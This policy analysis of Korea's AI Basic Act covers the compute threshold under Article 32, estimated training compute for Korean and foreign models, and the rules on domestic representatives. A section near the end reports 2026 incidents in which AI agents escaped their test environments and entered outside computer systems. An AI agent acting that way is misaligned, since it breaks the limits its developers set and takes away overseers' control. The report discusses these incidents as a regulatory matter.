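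The ministry then published a draft amendment to the decree on 21 May 2026 and took comments until 19 June. The amendment was to take effect on 21 July, along with the remaining parts of the amended Act. Shin & Kim's list of the main changes covers people who have difficulty using AI, public procurement, subsidies for AI services, venture funding and research institutes. None of these changes affects the safety threshold, and in November 2026 ZDNet Korea still reported it as 10^26, with the same two further conditions.

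## Whether any Korean model has crossed the threshold since January 2026

No Korean model with published training figures has come close to 10^26 FLOP. The best-documented models used between 1 and 3 × 10^24, so their developers would need roughly 40 to 90 times as much computation before Article 32 could apply. The government also said in January 2026 that no Korean model qualified, but it said the same of foreign models, which is harder to accept.

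### What the government said in January

Kim Kyeong-man, the science ministry's deputy minister for AI policy, briefed reporters on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. According to Asia News Network, the government believed that no existing AI model, "either in Korea or abroad", met the criteria for the safety duties. The reporter paraphrased this view without quoting an official, and the article does not list the models that the ministry had checked.

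The reference to foreign models was probably deliberate, because the same article reports a narrower claim about high-impact AI, that no *domestic* services fell into the category. The ministry had taken the same position on the compute threshold in September 2025, when it published the first draft of the decree. Asia Business Daily reported then that no domestic or international model met the 10^26 standard but that the government expected such models soon.

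It is less clear whether "the criteria" in January meant all three conditions or only the compute threshold. The difference matters for foreign models, since outside estimates had already put some American ones above 10^26, but not for Korean models if they all fall below the compute threshold. Officials also presented the safety duties as a world first, and by the government's own account they applied to nobody on the day the law took effect.

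The ministry had good information about Korean models because it helps pay for the largest ones. It runs a competition to build "sovereign" foundation models, meant to reduce Korea's dependence on foreign AI. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) explains that the government gives the chosen teams GPUs (the chips that do the training) and money for data, then narrows the field through evaluations every six months until 2027. The ministry can estimate how much training those GPUs allow, although it may know less about chips that the companies own or rent themselves.

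### Estimates for the largest models

SK Telecom, a mobile operator and one of the teams, has published the most useful figures. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token, and about 10 trillion training tokens. The six-times formula gives:

6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a fiftieth of the threshold.

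The company's hardware plan implies a similar total. SK Telecom expected to run 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days and assumed that each would sustain 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second, for a total of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is almost 30 percent more than the formula gives, but the training may not have used all the planned compute. SK Telecom later expanded the cluster to 1,536 chips. If all of them had run at the same speed for the full 75 days, the total would still have been only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

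SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers the successor, with 688 billion parameters. The number of active parameters stayed at 33 billion, but the number of training tokens fell to about 8.5 trillion, so the estimated training compute drops to 1.7 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

Upstage, a start-up, also published two generations of models. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says the first model has 102 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that 12 billion of those parameters were active. It also describes a successor with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, and about 12 trillion tokens of pre-training, the main phase of training.

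The other two teams in the 2026 competition are LG AI Research and Motif Technologies. *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) lists 37 billion active parameters for LG AI Research's K-EXAONE 2.0 and 13 billion for Motif Technologies' Motif 3 Beta. The table assumes 20 trillion training tokens for each model, the highest count in the reports from SK Telecom and Upstage.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Increase needed to reach 10^26 |
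|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 51 times |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 59 times |
| Solar Open 1 (Upstage) | 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | 69 times |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | 93 times |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | 37 billion | 20 trillion (assumed) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 23 times |
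| Motif 3 Beta (Motif) | 13 billion | 20 trillion (assumed) | 1.6 × 10^24 | 64 times |

The conclusion would change only if the assumption about LG were far off. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 37 billion active parameters, so it would reach the threshold only after training on about 450 trillion tokens, more than 22 times as many as Upstage used for its first model.

For Korean models whose active parameter or token counts are less certain, total parameter counts allow a rougher check. *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개* (권 and 서, 2026) describes K-EXAONE 2.0, with 750 billion parameters in total, as the largest model in Korea at its release on 31 July 2026. Even if a model of that size used every parameter for every token, it would need more than 22 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Any smaller model from Naver or NC AI, two other Korean developers of language models, would need still more tokens.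 A model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, would need about 167 trillion. The first K-EXAONE had 236 billion parameters in total, so it could not have used more than 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP on 20 trillion tokens.

The models' advertised sizes grew a lot during 2026, but estimated training compute fell at SK Telecom and Upstage. A.X K2 has a third more parameters than A.X K1 but used about 15 percent less compute. Solar Open 2 is nearly two and a half times the size of its predecessor but used about a quarter less. Both companies added experts, the separate blocks of a mixture-of-experts model, and trained on fewer but better-chosen tokens. SK Telecom had about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens for A.X K2, far more than its chips and schedule allowed it to use. Training on all of them would have brought the model to only 3.2 × 10^24 operations.

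LG has since released one more model, K-EXAONE 2.5. *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026) reports that LG opened it to outside developers on 9 November 2026 and that it is the second-round model with extra training. LG reports that the model's combined score on 24 tests rose by more than 70 percent in eight weeks. To add 10^26 FLOP in that time, LG would have needed about 23,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips running throughout, which is very unlikely.

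### What the estimates leave out

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious gap. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes another six. For A.X K2 to reach the threshold this way, SK Telecom would have had to generate and train on about 370 trillion tokens after pre-training. The hardware also makes this implausible. SK Telecom planned the pre-training around 512 B200s for about 70 days. Even a full year on those chips, at 40 percent of their quoted speed, would provide only about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

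Solar Open 2's training compute is harder to count because Upstage trained twelve specialist models, for different kinds of task, and used them as teachers for the final model. The compute used to train the specialists arguably belongs in the final model's total, because the final model learned their skills. But each specialist would have needed nearly eight times the compute of Solar Open 2's own pre-training to bring the total to the 10^26 threshold.

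Synthetic data, or text generated by another model, could also add to the total. About 6 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens in Upstage's main mixture were synthetic. If the model that generated them had 37 billion active parameters, generating them took about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would raise the estimate for Solar Open 2 by some 40 percent. Generating text that was later discarded would add more, and Upstage filtered its data heavily. Still, if Upstage discarded nothing, the generating model would have needed more than eight trillion active parameters to push the total over the threshold.

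Whether an older model's training compute counts toward the threshold may matter more in the long run. *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니* (정, 2026) explains that LG built K-EXAONE 2.0 by "upcycling", which means using the trained weights of an existing model to build a larger one. The draft decree referred to "cumulative" computation, which arguably includes the older model's training, since the new model's weights depend on it.

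Counting all of an older model's training toward a new model's total can give odd results, as Upstage's case shows. Upstage copied 5.69 billion parameters from Solar Open 1 into Solar Open 2, about 2.3 percent of the new model, and started the rest from random values. In a test on a slightly smaller model, copying parameters cut the training needed to reach a given error from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. That saving of about nine billion tokens is tiny next to the 20 trillion used to train Solar Open 1. Yet if all of Solar Open 1's training counts, Solar Open 2's total more than doubles, to 2.5 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

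None of this brings a current model close to the threshold, but it could affect when a Korean model first crosses it. If a developer builds each model on the last and doubles the training compute each time, the cumulative total is about twice the compute of the latest training run. Counting the older models' compute would therefore mean crossing the threshold about one generation sooner.

A company could also have trained a large model without telling anyone. Published figures cannot rule this out, though the number of chips makes it unlikely.

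### What crossing the threshold would take

Nvidia quotes a maximum speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second for the B200 in the 16-bit number format common in training. It is reasonable to assume that a real training run would achieve 40 percent of that, since SK Telecom assumed about 39 percent for the H200. Ten thousand B200s would then perform 9 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 129 days.

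The clusters that SK Telecom actually described would take years.

| Hardware | Assumed speed per chip | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 H200s, the original plan for A.X K1 | 3.84 × 10^14 | 8.1 years |
| 1,536 H200s, the later cluster for A.X K1 | 3.84 × 10^14 | 5.4 years |
| 512 B200s, the plan for A.X K2 | 9 × 10^14 | 6.9 years |
| 10,000 B200s | 9 × 10^14 | 129 days |

These times may be too short. If A.X K2 took 70 days on 512 chips, the formula implies that each chip did useful work at about 24 percent of its quoted speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about seven months to reach the threshold. Even at 40 percent of quoted speed, crossing it in a 70-day run would take about 18,400 B200s, 36 times as many as SK Telecom planned to use.

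The run would be expensive, but a government could afford it. At 40 percent utilisation, it takes about 31 million chip-hours, which would cost around 62 million dollars at two dollars per chip-hour, before staff, data, failed runs and smaller experiments. Korea also expects to have enough chips. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and to companies including Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Ten thousand would be about four percent of these. It would be harder to put them in one cluster, with fast connections between them, and reserve them for a single model while hospitals, universities and other companies are also asking for chips.

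To reach the threshold, a developer would also need a different kind of model. A model with 33 billion active parameters, like A.X K2, would have to train on about 505 trillion tokens, roughly 31 times SK Telecom's whole candidate pool. Training on only the 16.2 trillion tokens in that pool would require about a trillion active parameters. A more balanced design might have 300 billion active parameters and train on 56 trillion tokens, which gives 1.0 × 10^26. The developer would have to repeat data, produce much more of it synthetically, or spend a large share of the compute on reinforcement learning.

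Such a model would be expensive to run, because each token would take about nine times as much arithmetic as a token from A.X K2. SK Telecom designed A.X K2 to answer quickly, even where another design would have used the training compute more efficiently, and Upstage also presents its model's small number of active parameters as a strength. A company that plans to sell its model cheaply or give it away has good commercial reasons to stay below the threshold, regardless of the law.

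### The next models

The state competition is moving toward larger models, but they probably won't cross the threshold in its next round. On 18 August 2026, the ministry announced that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*). Lim Woo-hyung, LG's co-head of research, told 안 and 서 that LG needed a much larger model to compete with the leading companies abroad. In November, Lim said LG aimed to finish a "frontier-class" model by January 2027.

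Even if LG had started training on the day of the August announcement and continued until the end of January, it would have needed about 7,700 B200s throughout to reach 10^26. LG could have far more chips than SK Telecom, but fifteen times as many seems doubtful. Besides, "frontier-class" describes performance, which a developer can improve without a matching increase in compute. When LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, it compared the model with Chinese ones such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a model can match those on some tests without coming near the Korean threshold.

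The ministry planned to choose two final teams at the end of 2026 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 나선 SKT 'A.X K2'…성능 향상 비결은 데이터 '옥석 가리기'*). Fewer teams could mean more chips for each, but only 50% more if the ministry divided the same supply equally between two teams instead of three.

A separate national project is a more plausible route to the threshold. On 16 September 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, rejected calls for Korea to slow its AI development, arguing that a country that is catching up cannot moderate its pace as a leading country can. *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”* (박, 2026), which reported his remarks, lists a "national frontier AI model" among the projects the government intends to accelerate, separately from the sovereign models. The Investor's *Bae Kyung-hoon says stronger investment in GPUs, data and talent is needed* reports that the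 government has been discussing broader investment and trying to build public support for entering the frontier race.

The name does not show that the model will qualify. At 40 percent utilisation, a project with 2,000 B200s would need almost two years to reach 10^26 floating-point operations, and one with 20,000 would need about two months. The number of chips reserved for the main training run, and for how long, would therefore be a better guide to whether Article 32 applies than the total budget or the advertised parameter count.

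The ministry promotes the project, and if the model crosses the threshold, the ministry would also supervise the developer under Article 32. Bae said that Korea needs both an accelerator for research and working brakes for risk.

### When a Korean model might qualify

The earliest a Korean model could realistically cross the threshold is probably the second half of 2027. That assumes the government or a large company sets aside about 10,000 modern chips early that year, and that preparation and training go well. Without such a jump in compute, it could take much longer. A developer that doubled its training compute every six months from mid-2026 would cross in late 2028 if it started from the figure assumed for K-EXAONE 2.0, or in mid-2029 if it started from A.X K2's. Even that pace may be optimistic, since SK Telecom and Upstage both reduced their compute in the latest round. A Korean company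 could fall under Article 32 sooner by substantially modifying a foreign model already above the threshold.

The ministry's grace period may have ended by the second half of 2027, but officials said at the January 2026 briefing that they might extend it, depending on international standards and market conditions. A support desk is supposed to help companies work out whether the Act covers their systems, so a developer approaching the 10^26 threshold could ask for advice before it finishes training.

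A model that crosses the compute threshold must also meet the condition about advanced technology before Article 32 applies. Suppose a Korean developer crosses the threshold in 2028 with a model that is the best in Korea but well behind the best in the world. If the condition concerns methods, the model probably meets it, because Korean developers adopt new techniques quickly. A.X K2 already uses a recent method for reading only the most relevant parts of a long text, and Solar Open 2 replaces most of its standard attention layers with a cheaper type. If the condition requires performance among the world's best, the developer has a reasonable argument that Article 32 does not apply, though that argument would be harder to make if a press release had called the model "frontier-class".

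Developers would find it harder to avoid meeting the condition about broad and serious effects. The government wants a free AI chatbot for the whole population, and Upstage plans to reach ordinary users through Daum, a Korean web portal. LG has already supplied a smaller model, EXAONE 4.5, for a public safety reporting service and the review of new drugs. All four teams in the 2026 competition also published their models' weights. If the developer of a covered model did the same, people could remove its safeguards and use it in ways the developer never intended, so the developer could not easily argue that its own cautious use kept the effects small.

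## How the duties reach foreign frontier developers

Every documented Korean model was trained with far less compute than the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so for now Article 32 matters only if it binds foreign companies. The Act does apply to them, and at least two American models had probably passed the threshold before the Act took effect. But the ministry has no routine way to learn how much compute a foreign developer used. A domestic representative's tasks include submitting a developer's Article 32 results, and by August 2026 only Anthropic had finished appointing one.

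### Conduct abroad that affects Korea

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct outside Korea that affects the Korean market or users in Korea, wherever the developer or its servers are. 이 (2026), a lawyer at the Korean firm Yoon & Yang, writes in the column *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that the Act covers a foreign company if it offers a service with a Korean-language interface or earns revenue from users in Korea.

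Article 4 does not specify how large the effect must be. Korean competition law has long used almost the same wording. In a 2014 ruling on an air cargo cartel, the Supreme Court limited that wording to direct, significant and reasonably foreseeable effects. A court could well read Article 4 the same way.

Article 32 clearly applies to a foreign developer that trains a model and runs a paid chatbot on it for users in Korea, if the model meets the decree's three conditions. The same is true of a free chatbot, because the service only has to affect users in Korea.

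A foreign model may also reach Koreans only through a Korean company's product. Suppose a Korean bank builds a customer-service assistant on an American model that it accesses over the internet. Under the ministry's guidance, as Eichen describes it, the Article 32 duties stay with the American developer, whose sale to the bank affects the Korean market.

The bank could take on those duties by substantially modifying the AI. The examples in the guidance include retraining at least a third of the parameters (Eichen's text has "retaining", presumably a slip), fine-tuning that changes the AI's scope or risks, and integrating it with high-impact AI. Integration does not require access to the parameters, so if the bank started using the same model to assess loans, it might have to manage risks across the lifecycle of a model it cannot inspect. In October 2025, CCIA asked the ministry to separate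 the duties of companies that build AI from those of companies that integrate it into a service. The guidance separates them for the ordinary customer-service assistant, but not clearly for the loan tool.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. Suppose a foreign laboratory posts a model's parameters on a website abroad, and a Korean company downloads them and runs the model on its own servers. The laboratory may have no Korean revenue and no idea how many Koreans use the model. Article 4 probably still applies, because the laboratory has arguably "developed and provided" AI and can easily foresee that Koreans will use a popular model. The laboratory could reply that the effect is indirect, because the Korean company chose to offer the service. If the Korean company does not modify the model, the duties remain with the laboratory, over which the ministry has little power.

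This problem was mostly hypothetical for the open models of 2024 and 2025 with published figures. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the threshold.

Article 4 hardly applies to a model that nobody in Korea can use. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Financial News article *'AI 주권'시대...K-AI 생태계 구축 전략 시급* (이, 2026). The US government later partly lifted its controls on Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in Korea but offered Mythos 5.1 only to vetted institutions in the United States (김, 2026, *앤트로픽, 최상위 AI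 '페이블·미토스 5.1' 공개*). An attacker could in theory use Mythos 5.1 against Korean systems, but that would be the attacker's conduct more than Anthropic's. American export policy can therefore determine whether one of the most capable models falls under the Korean safety duties.

### Which foreign models exceed the threshold

The best-known public estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, an American research group. In 2025 it estimated that Elon Musk's company xAI used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP each to train Grok 3 and Grok 4, about five times the Korean threshold.

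The hardware makes this plausible. Musk's company described a training cluster that began with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip sustained 3.84 × 10^14 operations per second, the speed SK Telecom assumed for the similar H200, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 30 days. Both models would still be above the threshold if Epoch's estimates were too high by a factor of two or three.

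The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, is less certain. OpenAI called it its largest model so far but didn't publish a compute figure. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said each half-step in OpenAI's version numbers meant roughly ten times as much pre-training compute. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, so GPT-4.5 would be at about 2 × 10^26. If that estimate is too high by a factor of two, GPT-4.5 is only at the threshold.

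| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI estimate |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI estimate |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | Perhaps 2 × 10^26 | Inference from the version number |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Published parameters and tokens |

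OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have generally not disclosed the training compute of their 2026 models, so the evidence on whether these models exceed the threshold is mostly indirect. A cluster of 100,000 B200 chips running at 40 percent of their quoted speed would pass 10^26 operations in about 13 days. Models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 are therefore very likely above the threshold. Newer models do not always use more compute, though. Epoch argued in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had put more effort into post-training.

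Anthropic has made one indirect disclosure about its training compute. In December 2025, a month before the Korean Act took effect, it published the framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers training models above 10^26 operations. This shows that Anthropic considered itself such a developer, but the framework does not identify which model exceeded the threshold or by how much.

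A remark by the Korean science minister also suggests that the ministry thinks of the leading models as roughly this large. At a briefing for President Lee Jae-myung in July 2026, Bae Kyung-hoon said that Korea could match Anthropic's Mythos if the government supplied about 10,000 GPUs, according to 서 (2026), in *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"*. The government was then giving each team in its model competition 753 B200s. Ten thousand of those chips would reach 10^26 in about four months. The remark is weak evidence because Bae was arguing for a bigger budget, not estimating Anthropic's compute.

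### Why the ministry found no qualifying model

In January 2026 the ministry believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, but Epoch's estimates suggest that at least one met the compute threshold.

The decree's other two conditions could explain part of the difference. Grok 3 was almost a year old by then, and xAI could have argued that it no longer used the most advanced technology. That argument is much weaker for Grok 4, which was six months old and which xAI had promoted as the world's best model. Grok 4 also probably met the condition about broad and serious effects, since it was a general-purpose chatbot available to the many users of the social network X.

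These conditions cannot explain the ministry's similar statement in September 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, that statement concerned only the 10^26 standard. Both Grok models were already on the market by then.

A lack of disclosure is a better explanation. xAI had described its hardware but had not published an official figure for Grok 3's total training compute, so a ministry that counted only confirmed figures would have found no model above the threshold. SPRI, a Korean software policy institute, counted large models using Epoch's public database and warned that the database might omit models that developers keep confidential (SPRI, 2025). It downloaded the data on 6 February 2025, eleven days before xAI released Grok 3, so anyone using its count would have missed the first model to clearly pass the threshold. It is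 unclear whether the ministry used this count.

The ministry may also have been mistaken. Either way, its statement does not change the law, but it could protect a developer from punishment. Korean administrative law protects people who reasonably rely on an official position, so xAI could cite the January briefing if the ministry later penalized it for submitting nothing in early 2026. A general remark to reporters would protect xAI less than a written answer about Grok 4.

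### How the ministry could learn a model's compute

Unlike the EU's AI Act, Article 32 does not make developers notify the regulator when a model passes the compute threshold. The ministry can demand information under Article 40, but only when it finds or suspects a breach. Officials may then also enter the company's offices to examine records (BSA, 2025).

To suspect that a developer has breached Article 32, the ministry has to suspect that the developer's model is covered AI, which depends partly on the compute figure the ministry is trying to obtain. An estimate like Epoch's would probably be enough to support that suspicion. BSA's main complaint about Article 40 is that mere suspicion, or a complaint from anyone, can start an investigation. BSA wants the ministry to need reasonable grounds first, and a court's permission for inspections. The ministry could therefore probably ask xAI for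 Grok 4's training compute, but it could not routinely send the same demand to every foreign laboratory.

It is hard for Korean officials to get information from foreign developers. They can visit an office in Seoul, but the training records are probably in the United States. Refusing to hand over data does not lead directly to a fine, and the ministry has promised not to investigate during the grace period except in serious cases.

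The ministry will probably get better information through voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, Korea's AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with OpenAI on the safety of advanced AI (박, *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화*, 2026), and a day later the ministry signed one with Anthropic (*과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결*, 2026). The agreement with Anthropic includes assessing models for misuse in Korean and red-teaming autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software themselves. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The ministry could also ask about training compute in meetings held under these agreements, but a company could legally decline to answer.

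### What the domestic representative does

The Act requires large foreign operators with no address or place of business in Korea to appoint a domestic representative. Under Article 29 of the decree, an operator must do so if it meets any one of four tests:

- It had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year, which the International Trade Administration converts to $662 million.
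- It had revenue of at least 10 billion won, or about $6.6 million, from AI services in the previous year.
- It had an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- The ministry has fined it for disobeying an order to stop or correct a breach.

None of these tests refers to training compute. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic easily meet the revenue tests, but a new laboratory could use investors' money to train a very large model before it earned much revenue. It would have Article 32 duties if people in Korea used the model, but it would not need a representative until its revenue or number of Korean users grew enough to meet a test, or until the ministry had fined it.

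The Act gives a foreign operator's domestic representative three tasks. The representative submits the Article 32 results, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact AI, and supports the operator's measures for high-impact AI, including by checking that the documents are current and accurate. The representative can be a person or a company and need not be Korean, but it must have an address in Korea and be able to communicate in Korean. The operator reports the representative's contact details to the ministry and publishes them online.

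To comply with Article 32, the developer abroad must still do the safety work itself, and the representative mostly submits the results. If the representative breaks the law in carrying out its tasks, for example by failing to submit the results, Article 36 treats the breach as the developer's own. BSA wanted the decree to state that the representative is only a point of contact and is not itself liable, since qualified firms might otherwise refuse the job.

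The list of tasks omits two that matter for frontier AI: answering the ministry's questions during an investigation and reporting safety incidents. The ministry may therefore still have to send a demand for a compute figure to headquarters. It also expects incident reports quickly under its guidance, even though the list doesn't include them. Son, a reporter for the Korean technology site DigitalToday, includes regular contact with the ministry among the representative's duties, which may be how the ministry expects the job to work in practice.

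A foreign operator that fails to appoint a required representative can be fined 20 million won (about $13,000). According to 이, the decree sets the same amount for first and later breaches. The ministry can impose this fine without first issuing an order, whereas it must issue one before fining an operator for missing Article 32 safety results.

### Which developers have appointed one

Anthropic was the only foreign operator to have appointed a representative and completed the report to the ministry by 7 August 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026). Google had filed an application and was correcting it, and OpenAI had not finished reporting. xAI had evidently not finished either, although it is less clear that it has to report.

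Son reported in May that Anthropic's representative is its Korean subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, and that the person named is a legal executive from headquarters. OpenAI had recently appointed a representative under a separate requirement in Korea's privacy law, and said it would also comply with the AI Basic Act. A ministry official confirmed to Son that the Act's representative requirement applies to OpenAI.

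Article 36 requires operators without an address or place of business in Korea to have a representative there. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service, so a company whose foreign headquarters runs it needs a representative even if it also has a Korean subsidiary. This seems sensible, since a local sales office may know nothing about how headquarters trained a model.

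Companies seem to have delayed mainly for reasons other than the fine. The official who spoke to Son said that companies were still settling how much authority a representative should have, and that they worried more about the effects on their contracts and under international law than about the penalty. ZDNet Korea adds that the large developers saw no urgency because they already had working contacts with the ministry. Some may also have been waiting for the rules to change. A May 2026 bill by the lawmaker Cho In-cheol and others would give priority to a company's Korean subsidiary as its representative and require a permanent line of contact. Korea's privacy law already requires foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries to use them as representatives. Before that rule took effect in October 2025, the privacy regulator found that 16 such companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and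 OpenAI, had appointed law firms or other companies instead.

The ministry planned to meet the main foreign operators before the end of 2026 to press them to file.

### Article 32 in practice, and the escaped agents

As of early December 2026, there is no known public record of a foreign developer submitting results under Article 32, or of the ministry opening an inquiry or issuing an order under it. Any of these could have happened without a public record, because the Act does not require anyone to publish submissions and the ministry may handle questions privately. If none did, that would be consistent with the ministry's view in January that no model qualified.

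OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments and entered outside computer systems. These incidents were an obvious occasion to use the article. According to Eichen's summary, the ministry's guidance gives loss of control as an example of a safety incident, so the monitoring duty appears to be meant for such events.

Whether Article 32 applied to these events is harder to determine. An agent that escapes during a test in the United States and enters another American company's system has no clear effect on Korean users. If the agent enters a Korean system, the effect that Article 4 requires is much easier to show. A model still in testing also may not count as AI that the developer "provides". But once the developer sells the same model in Korea, it would find it hard to justify a lifecycle risk assessment that leaves out an escape during testing.

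Korea's response on record has been policy debate, not enforcement. *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI* (정, 2026) describes how rapid advances and a series of safety incidents strengthened calls in September to slow AI development, and presents "safe acceleration" as Korea's answer. Bae took that position two days later, rejecting a slowdown but asking for working brakes. In October, the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee criticized the ministry's 2027 spending plans, which set aside more than 6 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure but less than 30 billion won for safety and trust. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) links this criticism to repeated cases of agents escaping human control.

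Some lawmakers had already proposed new powers. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026) describes a 25 June bill by Kim Hyun and eleven others that would make operators define an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. Another bill, which Kim Sung-won and colleagues introduced on 3 August, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argued that the current Act contains only general rules on high-impact AI. That overlooks Article 32, though the mistake is understandable because nobody has visibly used that article. With state designation, the ministry would no longer have to rely, as it does now, on a foreign developer's own judgment that its model qualifies.

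The government's new national ethics principles, *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), also list AI that evades human control or copies itself as a possible danger. Under the principles, which have no legal force, suppliers should keep AI within its permitted authority and respond when it exceeds that authority. In November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at BKL, warned that the Act lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when AI acts on its own and causes an accident, ZDNet Korea reported.

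### The trade objection

American objections to these rules come mainly from industry. BSA accepts that Korea may want a contact for foreign companies, but it objects that the total revenue test counts worldwide sales, so a large American software company with only a few Korean customers has to appoint a representative. BSA wants the test to count only revenue from Korea. It also warned that broad investigation powers would discourage companies from putting data centers and laboratories in Korea, where officials could inspect them.

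The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticizes the compute threshold itself in *통합적 접근의 명암* (2025). It groups the threshold with labeling and the high-impact category as reporting duties that add administrative work without making companies more accountable. The criticism partly applies to Article 32, since a developer can submit its results and receive no reply. But the article also requires the developer to assess and reduce risks, and doing that properly takes more than paperwork.

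The US government has pressed Korea on digital rules more generally. In a joint fact sheet of November 2025, the two governments committed to ensuring that Korean laws on digital services do not discriminate against American companies. Their examples were network fees and online platform regulation, not AI safety. The International Trade Administration's guidance on the Act does not criticize Article 32. It describes the Korean system as flexible, contrasts it with the "more prescriptive EU model" and advises American companies to prepare for it.

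Korea would answer a charge of discrimination by saying that the rule treats all developers alike. The decree has no nationality test, so a Korean company whose model met the three conditions would have the same duties. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, also said in January that the Act rests on "the most basic level of global consensus", according to Asia News Network. That position has become easier to defend as other governments adopt similar rules. In November 2026, for example, Australia was preparing legislation on risk assessment and incident reporting for advanced AI, according to ZDNet Korea.

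The safety duties apply in the same terms to Korean and foreign developers, but for now only foreign developers, most of them American, have models large enough to qualify. Still, the threshold does not seem designed to protect Korean companies. The ministry took its figure from the United States, and it is ten times the EU's, so many foreign models are exempt too. Even at the EU's threshold of 10^25, none of the Korean models with estimates from 2026 would qualify. The requirement to appoint a representative is easier to criticize as protectionist because it applies only to foreign companies, but Korean developers do not need a representative, since the ministry can already deal with them directly.

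If the government builds the frontier model that Bae wants, the ministry will have to decide whether a model it paid for meets the conditions about advanced technology and serious effects. If it excused that model but enforced the duties against OpenAI or xAI for a comparable one, the American companies would have a much stronger case than they have now that they are being treated unequally.

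## The draft notice of August 2026 and what compliance would require

In August 2026 the science ministry was consulting on a new draft of the notice that Article 32 requires. The draft would add rules on counting compute, modifying another company's AI and reporting safety incidents. BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), which the software association filed on 24 August, quotes the main provisions on these. For risk assessment and the submission of results, the best guide is still the draft of September 2025, though the ministry may have changed those parts since.

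As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the ministry had finalised the notice. A ZDNet Korea article of 14 November described Article 32 using only the Act and the decree, but this is weak evidence that the notice was still a draft, since a short article could easily omit it. The duties in the Act and the three conditions in the decree have been binding since January, but the draft's compute rules and incident deadlines are not binding until the minister publishes a final version.

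### What changed after September 2025

The most visible change is to incident reporting. The 2025 draft gave operators seven days to report a serious incident, according to Baker Botts. The new draft requires a first report within 24 hours and two later reports.

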